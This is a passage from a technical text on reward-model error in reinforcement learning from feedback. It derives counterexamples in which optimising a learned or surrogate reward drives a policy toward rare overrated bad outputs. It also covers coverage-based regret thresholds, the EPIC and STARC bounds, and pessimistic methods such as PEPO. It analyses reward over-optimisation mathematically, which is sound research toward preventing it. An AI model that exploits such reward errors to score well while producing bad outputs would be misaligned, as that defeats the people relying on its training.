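In both examples so far, a single correct label on the rare answer would repair the reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case that is much harder to repair because the error is spread over many answers. A developer has a cheap surrogate for the true reward, such as a learned reward or a language model acting as judge, and can buy some expert labels to correct it before training.

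Their model has one good output with a true reward of 0, which stands for all equally good outputs, and $K$ bad outputs with a true reward of $-1$. The surrogate scores the good output correctly but gives every bad one a reward of $\gamma > 0$. The base model produces bad outputs with total probability $\epsilon$, so each has probability $\epsilon/K$. The surrogate is wrong by $1+\gamma$ on a share $\epsilon$ of the outputs, and its mean-squared error is

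$$\epsilon(1+\gamma)^2.$$

Take $K=100$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 1$. Each bad output then appears once in 10,000 samples, the mean-squared error is 0.04 and the mean absolute error is 0.02. Write $\beta = 1/\tau$ for the optimisation pressure, which rises as the penalty weakens. After training on the uncorrected surrogate, the share of bad outputs is

$$\frac{\epsilon e^{\beta\gamma}}{\epsilon e^{\beta\gamma} + 1 - \epsilon}.$$

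This reaches one half when $\beta = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$, which is about 4.6 here. At $\beta = 10$, 99.6% of outputs are bad.

Suppose the developer samples outputs from the base model, pays for expert labels on them, and replaces the surrogate's score with the true reward on each labelled output. This is the coupon collector's problem: someone who collects cards at random soon has most of the set but waits a long time for the last few. After $n$ labels, the expected number of bad outputs that remain unlabelled is

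$$K\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{K}\Big)^n \approx K e^{-n\epsilon/K},$$

which falls to 1 when $n$ is about $(K/\epsilon)\log K$, or 46,000 in this example. The table gives the progress of the repair. The last column assumes that exactly the expected number remain unlabelled and that $\beta = 10$.

| Labels bought | Bad outputs still unlabelled | Mean-squared error | Bad outputs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
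| 0 | 100 | 0.04 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 0.036 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 37 | 0.015 | 98.8% |
| 46,000 | 1 | 0.0004 | 69% |

If a single bad output is left unlabelled, it makes up most of what the trained model produces. Once the developer labels that one too, the share of bad outputs drops below one in a million. So the mean-squared error can fall by 99% while most of the trained model's outputs are still bad.

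Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a theorem with the same dependence on $K$ and $\epsilon$ but a smaller constant. For these numbers, it guarantees at least a 95% chance that 12 or more bad outputs remain unlabelled with up to about 7,100 labels. Twelve such outputs would make up 96% of the trained model's outputs at $\beta = 10$.

The label count is large partly because the repair rule lets each label correct only one output, whereas a real reward model generalises from its training examples. If all 100 bad outputs shared an obvious fault, such as an invented test result in a medical note, one labelled example might correct them all, and 300 labels would have a 95% chance of including one. $K$ is therefore better understood as the number of unrelated faults than as the number of bad texts. The count also assumes that the labelled outputs are typical of the base model, and other ways of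 choosing outputs need far fewer labels.

### A limit on every learner

In the constructions above, a particular policy trained on a particular learned reward fails. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that, in the worst case, no method using the same data can avoid this failure, even if it ignores the learned reward and chooses a policy in some other way.

Their theorem concerns one-step problems with two answers per prompt, rewards between 0 and 1, and $N$ noisy ratings. The learner has a finite set $\mathcal F$ of candidate reward functions. Here $\varepsilon$ is the mean-squared error, under the data distribution, of the best candidate in $\mathcal F$. The coverage budget $C$, which has nothing to do with answer C, limits how rare answers can be: in the construction, the rarer answer to each prompt has probability $1/C$, so a policy that always gives it does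 so $C$ times as often as the data. For every learner, there is some true reward consistent with these limits for which the expected regret is at least

$$\frac{1}{48}\left(\sqrt{C\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{C\log_2|\mathcal F|}{N}}\right).$$

The second term is the usual effect of limited data and shrinks as $N$ grows, but the first does not. The theorem requires $C \ge 2$, $\varepsilon \le 1/(32C)$ and $N \ge C\log_2|\mathcal F|$.

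The first term comes from a group of prompts that makes up half of the prompt distribution. For each of them, the common answer has a true reward of 0.5, and the rare answer is either better or worse than that by $\sqrt{2C\varepsilon}$. The direction varies from prompt to prompt, and knowing it for one prompt gives no information about the others. Every candidate in $\mathcal F$ scores both answers at 0.5, so the candidates are of no help. Their error is confined to the rare answers to half of the prompts, which gives a mean-squared error of

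$$\frac12 \times \frac1C \times 2C\varepsilon = \varepsilon.$$

The learner could still work out the directions from the ratings, so the construction uses about $43N\varepsilon$ prompts, enough that each rare answer gets too few ratings. For example, if $C = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $N = 100{,}000$, there are 430 prompts, and the rare answer to each has a true reward of either 0.64 or 0.36. Each rating is a yes or a no, and the chance of a yes equals the true reward. Each rare answer receives 1.2 ratings on average. One rating indicates the right direction 64% of the time, and even 13 ratings would do so only about 86% of the time.

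A learner that chose wrongly at all 430 prompts would have a regret of 0.071 from them. The proof guarantees an expected regret of at least 0.018 from these prompts for some pattern of directions. This lower bound is about 25 times the best candidate's mean absolute error on the same prompts, which is 0.0007.

Three features of the theorem limit what it shows. First, $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best available candidate, so the result is about a set of reward functions too limited to express the truth, not about the distance between the true reward and one fitted $\hat R$. Second, the number of prompts grows with the number of ratings. With a fixed set of prompts, enough ratings would eventually reveal every direction. Third, the true reward that causes trouble depends on the learner. A learner that always gives the common answer does perfectly when all the rare answers are worse.

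Lee and colleagues add that the regret is no larger in order of magnitude than the best candidate's largest single error, which is $\sqrt{2C\varepsilon}$, or 0.14 in the example. They cite earlier work in which a different fitting method keeps regret to the order of the largest error, with no extra factor for coverage. A bound on the largest error would therefore give a developer real assurance, but a data-weighted average provides that bound only if the rarest answers are common enough.

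### How training could produce such a reward

A counterexample refutes a guarantee but does not show how often the failure occurs. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes a similar point about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The textbook calls the law a useful warning but "not a theorem about every reward model".

The harmful reward is given in the three-answer example and in the models of Gans and of Dandapanthula and colleagues. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which ordinary fitting produces one. Two prompts are equally common, and the first of two answers is better by 1/8 for both. Ratings for one prompt are 3/4 higher than for the other, whichever answer is given. The better answer makes up a quarter of the data for that prompt and three quarters for the other, so the worse answer has the higher average rating, 0.56 against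 0.31. Regression must choose between two candidate rewards, neither of which can represent the difference between the prompts. The first has the correct gap between the answers, and the second gives each answer its average rating. With enough data, regression on the ratings almost always picks the second, and the greedy policy then gives the worse answer every time.

Rare data don't cause that failure, since every prompt-answer pair makes up at least an eighth of the data. The error isn't hidden either, since its root-mean-square is 0.32. The case proves that fitting can select a harmful reward even with unlimited data, but it gives no reason to think a rare, well-hidden error is more likely.

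For rare answers, the outcome depends on how the reward model generalises. If C makes up one answer in 10,000, a dataset of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of not containing it, and the model must then infer C's score from other answers. A maximiser will choose a bad answer if even one is overrated enough to rank first. Suppose there are 1,000 bad answers outside the data and the reward model has a 0.1% chance of overrating each one that much. If these errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 63%. Real errors are not independent, because similar answers receive similar scores, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

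The policy also has to find the overrated answer. The formulas above assume that training reaches the exact optimum, which Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation. In practice, training reinforces answers that the policy has sampled. If C appears once in a million answers, a run that samples 25,000 answers from the starting policy has a 2.5% chance of producing it. The danger is greater when C resembles other answers that also score well, because reinforcing those can make C more common before the policy has sampled it.

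## Proofs that positive coverage gives a safe error threshold

The counterexamples work because one can choose the data distribution $D$ after setting the limit on the average error. If $D$ is instead fixed before that limit and gives every state-action pair a positive probability, then for any chosen loss of return there is an error level below which no learned reward can cause a greater loss.

### Deriving the threshold

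The proof uses only standard facts about return and optimal policies. In a decision process with finitely many states and actions, let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy for the true reward $R$, let $\hat\pi$ be an optimal policy for the learned reward $\hat R$, and let $v = \hat R - R$ be the error at each state-action pair.

Return is visitation times reward, so the regret of $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$(1-\gamma)\,\text{regret} = \sum_{s,a} \big(d^{\pi^*}(s,a) - d^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\big)\,R(s,a).$$

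Under $\hat R$, the policy $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$:

$$0 \le \sum_{s,a} \big(d^{\hat\pi}(s,a) - d^{\pi^*}(s,a)\big)\,\hat R(s,a).$$

Adding the two lines leaves only the error:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\text{regret} \le \sum_{s,a} \big(d^{\hat\pi}(s,a) - d^{\pi^*}(s,a)\big)\,v(s,a).$$

A share of time lies between 0 and 1, so two shares differ by at most 1. (Counted in discounted visits instead of shares, they differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.) The right-hand side is therefore at most $\sum|v|$. Since $D(s,a)/D_{\min}$ is at least 1 at every pair,

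$$\sum_{s,a}|v(s,a)| \le \frac{1}{D_{\min}}\sum_{s,a} D(s,a)\,|v(s,a)| = \frac{d_{1,D}(R,\hat R)}{D_{\min}}.$$

Putting the lines together gives

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{d_{1,D}(R,\hat R)}{(1-\gamma)\,D_{\min}}.$$

To keep regret below a limit $L$, it is enough that the mean absolute error stays below

$$\varepsilon = L\,(1-\gamma)\,D_{\min}.$$

This is the safety threshold. It depends on neither the true reward nor the transition probabilities, so a developer can calculate it without knowing either.

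The inequality with only $v$ in it also shows that the harmful errors are overestimates at pairs that $\hat\pi$ visits more than $\pi^*$ does and underestimates at pairs that $\pi^*$ visits more. In the three-answer example, the only error is an overestimate of 2.1 on answer C, so the bound is 2.1. The actual regret is 2, and the difference of 0.1 is the amount by which $\hat R$ scores C above A.

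Training seldom reaches the exact optimum. If the trained policy's return under $\hat R$ is $\delta$ below the maximum, the same proof holds, but the bound on regret increases by $\delta$.

A similar threshold holds for the root-mean-square error. The squared differences between the two policies' visitation shares add up to at most 2, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{D_{\min}}}\; d_{2,D}(R,\hat R).$$

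This bound is 2.97 in the example, slightly worse than 2.1. It has an advantage when errors are spread out, because it grows with $1/\sqrt{D_{\min}}$ instead of $1/D_{\min}$.

Both thresholds are sufficient but not necessary. In the three-answer example, doubling every reward would fail both tests even though it does no harm. A developer can avoid some of these false alarms by rescaling or shaping $\hat R$ before measuring the error, because neither changes its optimal policies. In Gans's example of a reward with a spurious component, the rarest output has probability 0.02. The raw error of 0.20 gives a regret bound of 10, which is useless when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. After rescaling, the error is 0.011 and the bound is 0.54, close to the actual regret of 0.5.

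### How tight the threshold is

No formula that uses only $L$, $\gamma$ and $D_{\min}$ can give a higher safe error threshold. When there is only one prompt, overrating the rarest answer can cause a regret of $\Delta$ at an average error barely above $D_{\min}\Delta$, which is the threshold for $L=\Delta$.

The factor $1-\gamma$ is also necessary. For example, an agent might stay in one state forever and choose at each step between two actions, one of which earns 0.1 less than the other. If $\hat R$ overrates the worse action by slightly more than 0.1, the agent chooses it at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the regret adds up to 10.

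The formula can still be too cautious for a particular reward. In the three-answer example, the smallest gap between the best answer and another is 0.5, so any regret below 0.5 must be zero. The formula multiplies this gap by the smallest probability to give a threshold of $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$. This is too cautious because it combines B's gap with C's probability.

The exact threshold is the smallest average error that can bring a wrong answer level with A. For C, the errors on the two answers must close a gap of 2. The average error is smallest when the whole error falls on C, the rarer answer, which gives $0.01 \times 2 = 0.02$. For B, the smallest average error is $0.39 \times 0.5 = 0.195$. Any mistake therefore needs an average error of at least 0.02, four times the general threshold. The $\hat R$ in the example causes a mistake with an error of 0.021, just above this minimum.

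The same reasoning explains why every finite problem has a positive error threshold below which optimising $\hat R$ causes no regret. There are finitely many deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, so there is a smallest positive regret $g$ among them. (If they all have zero regret, no error can do harm.) If the error is below $g(1-\gamma)D_{\min}$, every deterministic policy that is optimal for $\hat R$ has regret below $g$, and therefore zero regret. Randomising between these policies also gives zero regret, because the return is an average of theirs.

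This stronger guarantee is harder to use. A problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions has $10^{1000}$ deterministic policies, and the two best returns may be almost equal. Calculating $g$ also requires the true reward, which the developer doesn't have.

### When a pair has no coverage

The threshold approaches zero as $D_{\min}$ does, and when $D_{\min}$ is zero there may be no threshold. For example, if C never appears in the data, the distance can be 0 while the regret is 2, so no positive $\varepsilon$ is safe for any regret limit up to 2.

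A gap in coverage is harmless if no policy can reach the uncovered pair, or if every policy visits it equally often, because the pair's score then cannot change how policies rank. The gap is harmful if visiting the pair too often or too rarely would cause a loss greater than $L$, because an arbitrarily high or low score can lead the optimised policy to do either.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026), a survey of guarantees that hold with high probability, states the corresponding result for learning from a fixed dataset: when the coverage ratio is infinite, consistent policy improvement is impossible "without further assumptions". An assumption that links the missing pair to others would help. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, for example, the data may determine the score of an answer that nobody has labelled.

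Proofs for continuous states and actions need an assumption of this kind, because a single point usually has probability zero and there is no $D_{\min}$. Gleave and colleagues point out that a policy may spend all its time on a set of transitions that has no weight under $D$, where the reward can vary without changing the distance. They therefore assume that the reward changes no faster than a fixed rate, so a large error at one point implies errors nearby. Their bound replaces the coverage ratio with a measure of how far the data's probability would have to move to match the policies' transitions.

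### What size costs

Take a problem with 10,000 pairs, all equally common in the data, so that $D_{\min} = 0.0001$. Let $\gamma = 0.99$ and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The highest conceivable return is then 100. A permitted regret of 10 is a tenth of that, which is not a strict standard, but the threshold is

$$10 \times 0.01 \times 0.0001 = 0.00001.$$

The average error must stay below one hundred-thousandth of the reward scale. The table shows how the requirement changes with the number of pairs when coverage stays equal.

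| Pairs | Limit on mean absolute error | Limit on root-mean-square error | Average draws until a given pair appears | Average draws until all pairs have appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.0071 | 100 | 520 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00071 | 10,000 | 98,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.000071 | 1,000,000 | 14 million |

$D_{\min}$ is largest when the data covers all pairs equally. If one of the 10,000 pairs were a hundred times rarer than the rest, the limit on the mean absolute error would be about a hundred times lower.

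If the permitted regret is a fixed fraction of the highest conceivable return, the factors of $1-\gamma$ cancel, and the threshold no longer depends explicitly on the discount factor. It equals that fraction times the reward scale times $D_{\min}$.

The threshold is so small mostly because it limits the average error. Skalse and colleagues use the fact that if no single error exceeds $\eta$, no policy's return changes by more than $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, and regret is at most twice that. In the problem with 10,000 pairs, keeping every error to at most 0.05 would keep regret within 10, and this would hold for any number of pairs. The limit on the average has to be 5,000 times smaller because the entire error could be on one pair.

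Checking that an error is below the threshold also requires many labelled samples. A pair of probability $p$ takes $1/p$ draws on average to appear once, so a test set much smaller than $1/D_{\min}$ will often miss the rarest pair. If one pair's reward gives no information about another's, the labels needed for the check would be nearly enough to write down the true reward directly. The threshold is useful in practice only where the developer has good reason to trust how the reward model generalises.

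For language models, sampling answers from the model itself gives positive coverage, so a safe error threshold exists, but it is too small to be practical. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of $10^{-100}$, so keeping regret below 1 would require an average error below $10^{-100}$.

### Counting only the pairs that policies visit

$D_{\min}$ is often the wrong quantity, because the rarest pair may be one that no policy visits much. The derivation can use the coverage ratio instead. Let $C$ be the larger of the coverage ratios of $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Neither policy visits any pair more than $C$ times as often as the data contain it, so their visitation shares differ by at most $C\,D(s,a)$, and

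$$\text{regret} \le \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\; d_{1,D}(R,\hat R).$$

A visitation share is at most 1, so $C$ is never above $1/D_{\min}$, and it can be far below.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 equally common prompts, each with three answers in the proportions 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. $D_{\min}$ is now 0.00001. But the policy does not affect how often users send each prompt, so the coverage ratio is still at most 100. For a permitted average regret of 0.5, this ratio gives a threshold of 0.005, the same as with one prompt, whereas $D_{\min}$ would give 0.000005. Rare answers lower the ratio-based threshold, but adding prompts does not, as long as prompts have the same distribution in the data as among users.

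The same argument gives a bound for comparisons. With one prompt, regret is at most $v(\hat y) - v(y^*)$, the error in the predicted gap between the chosen answer $\hat y$ and the best answer $y^*$. If a share $q$ of the comparisons are between these two answers, regret is at most the mean absolute gap error divided by $q$. In the three-answer example, 2.5% of comparisons are between A and C and the mean absolute gap error is 0.085, so the bound is 3.5.

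*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) distinguishes the coverage ratio of a single policy from the maximum over all policies, and notes that the best policy's ratio is often much smaller. In the three-answer example, it is $1/0.6 \approx 1.7$, while the maximum is 100. The small ratio does not help here, because the bound also includes $\hat\pi$, which picks C. Since $\hat\pi$ is unknown before training, a threshold set in advance has to use the maximum. Methods that change the optimisation itself can work under a weaker coverage condition.

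Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define coverability as the lowest maximum ratio of policy visitation to data that any choice of data can achieve. They prove that it equals the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the highest visitation that any policy can give the pair. They work with tasks of fixed length, but the argument carries over to discounted visitation. Let $h(s,a)$ be the highest visitation of a pair. If the maximum ratio is $C$, then $C\,D(s,a) \ge h(s,a)$ for every pair, and summing over pairs gives $C \ge \sum h$ because $D$ sums to 1. Data distributed in proportion to $h$ achieves this lower bound.

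In the three-answer example, a policy can choose any one answer all the time, so the sum is 3 and the best data contain each answer equally often. With such data, the threshold for a regret of 0.5 rises from 0.005 to 0.167, but the error of $\hat R$ would be 0.7, far above it.

Coverability never exceeds the number of pairs, and Xie and colleagues show that it can be much smaller when much of the state is irrelevant. For example, an environment might have 10 relevant states and 4 actions, with each observation also including one of 1,000 background images drawn at random. There are 40,000 pairs, but a given image appears no more than a thousandth of the time under any policy, so coverability is at most 40. With equal coverage, the threshold is 1,000 times higher than the one based on $D_{\min}$.

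### The regret bound for EPIC

Gleave and colleagues prove a lemma that closely resembles the bound above:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2K}{1-\gamma}\; d_{1,D}(R,\hat R).$$

The factor 2 appears because the proof bounds two differences between returns separately. The condition on $K$ is also stricter than a bound on the coverage ratio, since $K\,D$ must be at least as large as the probability of each transition under both optimal policies at every time step. Suppose an agent takes one action in its starting state and never returns there, with $\gamma = 0.99$, and that action makes up 1% of the data. The agent spends 1% of its discounted time on that state and action, so the coverage ratio there is 1. But it is there with certainty at the first step, so $K$ must be at least 100.

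Their main theorem replaces the raw error with EPIC, the distance that removes shaping and scale before comparing rewards:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; d_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

The constant 16 is the product of three factors. The first is 2, because the mean absolute difference between the standardised rewards is at most twice the EPIC distance. The lemma gives another factor of 2. Undoing the standardisation gives a factor of at most 4, because the canonical reward is a sum of four terms, none larger than $\|R\|_2$.

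In the three-answer example, $K$ is 100, $\|R\|_2$ is 0.84 and the EPIC distance under $D$ is 0.37, so the theorem bounds the regret at about 500. The maximum possible regret is 2, and the raw error gave a bound of 2.1. With equal coverage, $K$ falls to 3 and the bound to about 35, still far above the maximum. To guarantee a regret below 0.5, the EPIC distance would have to be below 0.0004 under $D$, or 0.012 under equal coverage.

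In larger problems, $K$ is the largest factor in the bound. Gleave and colleagues give $K \le |S|^2|A|$ when all transitions are covered equally, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. A problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 state-action pairs but 10 million transitions, so $K$ can be as large as 10 million. With that $K$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\|R\|_2 = 1$, the distance must be below $6 \times 10^{-10}$ for the bound to guarantee regret under 10.

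Gleave and colleagues advise leaving out transitions that cannot occur, which lowers $K$, sometimes by a lot. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes an agent that moves one cell at a time on a 10-by-10 grid. Four actions and 100 cells allow 40,000 combinations of start, action and destination, but fewer than 400 are possible. However, the proof uses the formula for EPIC as a distance between standardised rewards, which may not hold once coverage is restricted to possible transitions. Skalse and colleagues note that this invalidates some of the theoretical results.

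Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a distance whose canonical reward has eight terms instead of four, which is meant to make it more accurate when few transitions have been sampled. They prove a bound of the same form with $32K$ in place of $16K$. The theorem still requires a finite $K$, so it gives no guarantee for a policy that makes transitions outside the coverage distribution. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes EPIC as an upper bound on the difference in performance without mentioning $K$ or the condition that it be finite.

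### The two-sided bound for STARC

Skalse and colleagues prove a bound for STARC, their family of distances that also removes differences with no effect under the environment's own dynamics. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be any two policies such that $\hat R$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Then moving from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ loses at most

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\; d_{\text{STARC}}(R,\hat R),$$

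where all returns are under the true reward and $U$ is a constant for the environment and the chosen distance. The policies need not be optimal, so the bound also covers a training run that stops early.

The bound on the loss is relative to the range of achievable returns, whereas EPIC's is relative to $\|R\|_2$. Skalse and colleagues object that $\|R\|_2$ can be large when the range is tiny, and they prove that EPIC gives no bound of the STARC form in any environment. For example, an agent chooses between actions $a$ and $b$, and a fair coin then decides which of two states comes next. Action $a$ earns 1 for heads and $-1$ for tails, and $b$ earns the reverse, so both average zero. The true reward also adds 0.01 for $a$ and subtracts 0.01 for $b$, while the learned reward does the opposite.

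The coin-dependent amounts make up nearly all of both rewards, so the EPIC distance with equal coverage is only 0.01. Yet optimising the learned reward gives the policy that always picks $b$, which is the worst one available. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its regret is 0.2, the full gap between the best and worst policies. This is consistent with EPIC's theorem, which allows a regret of up to 3.2. STARC averages over the coin, which leaves two exactly opposite rewards, so the STARC distance is the maximum possible.

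Which scale is better depends on the use. For a developer who will run the policy in a known environment, losing all the reward at stake is a failure, and a distance of 0.01 would be badly misleading. But if the coin might later be replaced by an outcome that the agent controls, the rewards of 1 and $-1$ would matter far more than the 0.01, and the two reward functions would agree on nearly everything important. An absolute scale also makes sense when rewards have real units, since losing all of the 0.2 might not matter if it were in euros.

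Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some positive constant, there are always two policies that $\hat R$ ranks wrongly or as equal and whose true returns differ by at least that constant times the range times the STARC distance. Their proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit totals, which makes return a linear function of the point. The set of these points contains a small ball. One can draw a line through the centre of the ball along which the return under $\hat R$ stays constant while the true return changes, and this change is larger when the two rewards disagree more. The policies at the two ends of the line are tied under $\hat R$, so an optimiser could move from the better one to the worse.

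A large STARC distance thus proves that $\hat R$ ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but not that its optimal policy is bad. If $\hat R$ gave C a harmless score of 0.9, the STARC distance would still be 0.74, because $\hat R$ would rank C above B.

EPIC has no such lower bound, because the distance can be large between rewards that rank policies identically under all dynamics. Gleave and colleagues argue that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment. For example, if the next state is random regardless of the agent's action and rewards depend only on states, all policies earn the same return and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem because its lower bound is specific to an environment and shrinks with the range of returns, which is zero in this example.

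With bounds on both sides, any other distance that has both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. The constants still matter for safety, but the theorem proves only that they exist. If the distance uses a $D$-weighted $L_2$ norm, the proof needs a bound on the largest single error, which introduces a factor of $1/\sqrt{D_{\min}}$. Rare data therefore weaken this guarantee too, but the effect is easy to overlook because the factor is inside $U$.

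For one prompt with three answers and equal weights, the same steps give a $U$ of about 2.3. A STARC distance below about 0.11 then guarantees a regret below a quarter of the range, or 0.5 in the example. In large environments, even calculating the distance can take a lot of computation. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that the versions of STARC based on value functions need an iterative calculation that can take as much computation as training a policy, and that comparing rewards directly was supposed to avoid this.

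## Proofs for data that cover only some behaviour

If some answers never appear in the data, or appear once in a billion samples, ordinary optimisation has no usable error threshold. Developers can often cover the best policy $\pi^*$ by collecting examples of good behaviour, but the regret bound based on coverage ratios also requires coverage of the optimised policy $\hat\pi$, which is unknown before training. Developers can still get guarantees if they change the optimisation so that $\hat\pi$ gains nothing from poorly covered pairs.

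### Pessimism: covering one good policy

Pessimism means lowering the learned reward where data are scarce before optimising it. Suppose the lowered reward $\underline R$ is never above the true reward at any pair, and $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\underline R$. Write $\underline J$ for the return under $\underline R$. Then the regret $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$ equals

$$\big[J(\pi^*) - \underline J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\underline J(\pi^*) - \underline J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\underline J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

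The second bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under $\underline R$. The third is at most zero because $\underline R$ never overestimates the true reward. Regret is therefore at most the first bracket, the amount by which $\underline R$ underestimates the value of the truly best policy, and this bound does not depend on errors on any other policy.

In the three-answer example, suppose a developer has 100 labelled answers: 60 of A, 39 of B and one of C. The developer subtracts $2.5/\sqrt{n}$ from each score, where $n$ is the number of times the answer appears. The scores fall from 1, 0.5 and 1.1 to 0.68, 0.10 and −1.40, all below the true rewards. The greedy policy now picks A, and the proof guarantees a regret of at most 0.32. If C were absent from the data, the developer would give it the lowest possible score and the guarantee would stay the same.

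Pessimism can also miss improvements. If C's true reward were 2 instead of −1, the same penalty would still lead the policy to pick A and earn 1 less than it could. The proof also works with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so pessimism guarantees a return close to that of the best policy that the data cover well.

### Where maximum likelihood fails

Zhu and colleagues prove that ordinary fitting can lack this guarantee even when the fitted reward converges to the truth in their comparison-based semi-norm. Their example has one prompt and four answers, with rewards that are weighted sums of three features. The true weights are $(-1, 0.1, 0.9)$. No answer has the third feature, whose weight is included only because the fit requires the weights to sum to zero.

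| Answer | Features | True reward | Comparisons that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $n-1$ |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | $n$ |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |

People compare $a_1$ with $a_2$ in all but one of the $n$ comparisons, which is enough to estimate the second weight accurately. Only the remaining comparison, of $a_2$ with $a_3$, gives evidence about the first weight. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the worse answer, $a_2$, has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood normally makes the first weight positive, so $a_2$ scores above $a_3$ and $a_1$ scores above $a_4$. The greedy policy then picks $a_1$ or $a_2$, with a regret of at least 1.

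The expected regret is therefore about 0.27 when $n$ is large, and more comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ do not reduce it. The theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 for every $n > 1$. One step of the proof assumes $n > 500$, but the result also holds for smaller samples. When $a_2$ beats $a_3$, the first weight is positive unless there are at least six comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ and $a_1$ wins more than 80% of them. The chance of this is never much above 2%.

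The problem has little effect on the semi-norm because the semi-norm averages over comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, the first weight comes out near 1.36 instead of −1. This error of 2.36 affects one comparison in 10,000, so it adds only $2.36/\sqrt{10{,}000} \approx 0.024$ to the semi-norm.

The pessimistic version considers every set of weights within a small semi-norm distance of the fitted ones, and values each policy by the worst of them. For an answer with features $\phi$, this amounts to subtracting

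$$f\,\big\|(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2}\phi\big\|_2,$$

where $f$ is the radius of the set and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. For $a_4$ the second factor stays near 1, so the deduction vanishes as data accumulate. For $a_1$ and $a_2$ it grows as $\sqrt n$, so their deduction stays large. The pessimistic policy may pick $a_3$ at first, with a regret of 0.1, but it moves to $a_4$ once $n$ is large enough. With high probability its regret is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt n$.

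In this example the data cover $a_4$, which appears in no comparison, but not $a_2$, which appears in every one. For a reward built from features, coverage depends on whether the comparisons isolate the features that matter, so counting how often an answer appears can be misleading.

Zhu and colleagues extend the guarantee to any linear reward whose best policy the comparisons cover in this sense, and prove that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards and is about 150 if they range from −5 to 5. The exact method doesn't carry over to a reward model that is a full neural network, so they suggest keeping the policy near its starting point as a practical substitute.

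### Pessimism without knowing the data distribution

Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Its implicit reward for an answer is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference policy. Existing pessimistic versions of DPO have guarantees only if the developer knows, at least approximately, the distribution that produced the answers. Developers often don't know this distribution. For example, the answers in UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, come from a pool of models that includes proprietary ones.

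*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into $L$ separate subsets and trains one policy on each. Training adds two losses to each answer's record against another, so 8 wins out of 10 count as 8 out of 12, and a single win counts as 1 out of 3. When PEPO generates text, it weights each answer by the lowest probability that any of the $L$ policies gives it, after correcting for differences in the policies' baselines. An answer that one policy overrates because of chance results in its subset therefore gains little.

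Their theorem uses the average coverage ratio of a policy,

$$\bar C_\pi = \sum_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)^2}{D(s,a)},$$

which is 1.67 for always answering A in the three-answer example and 100 for always answering C. For finite numbers of prompts and answers, PEPO's shortfall against any chosen policy depends only on that policy's own ratio. The known guarantee for standard DPO depends on the largest ratio over all policies.

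This has little direct bearing on language models, because the number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of possible answers. The theorem also requires 19 policies even for one prompt, three answers and 95% confidence, whereas Barla and colleagues used two or three in their main experiments. Using more policies made results worse for two of the models, because each policy then learned from less data. Barla and colleagues call extending the theorem to general classes of policy an open question.

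PEPO's practical results are still encouraging. It beat the starting model 76% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. A pessimistic form of DPO that relies on knowing the data distribution won 71% and 83% of the time. PEPO needs more computation at generation time. Its exact version proposes answers until one passes a random test, which takes longer when the policies disagree.

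### Keeping the policy near the data

The second approach leaves $\hat R$ alone and limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy, which here is the policy that produced the data. The useful measure of distance is the chi-squared divergence between visitation distributions,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(d^\pi(s,a) - d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)} = \bar C_\pi - 1.$$

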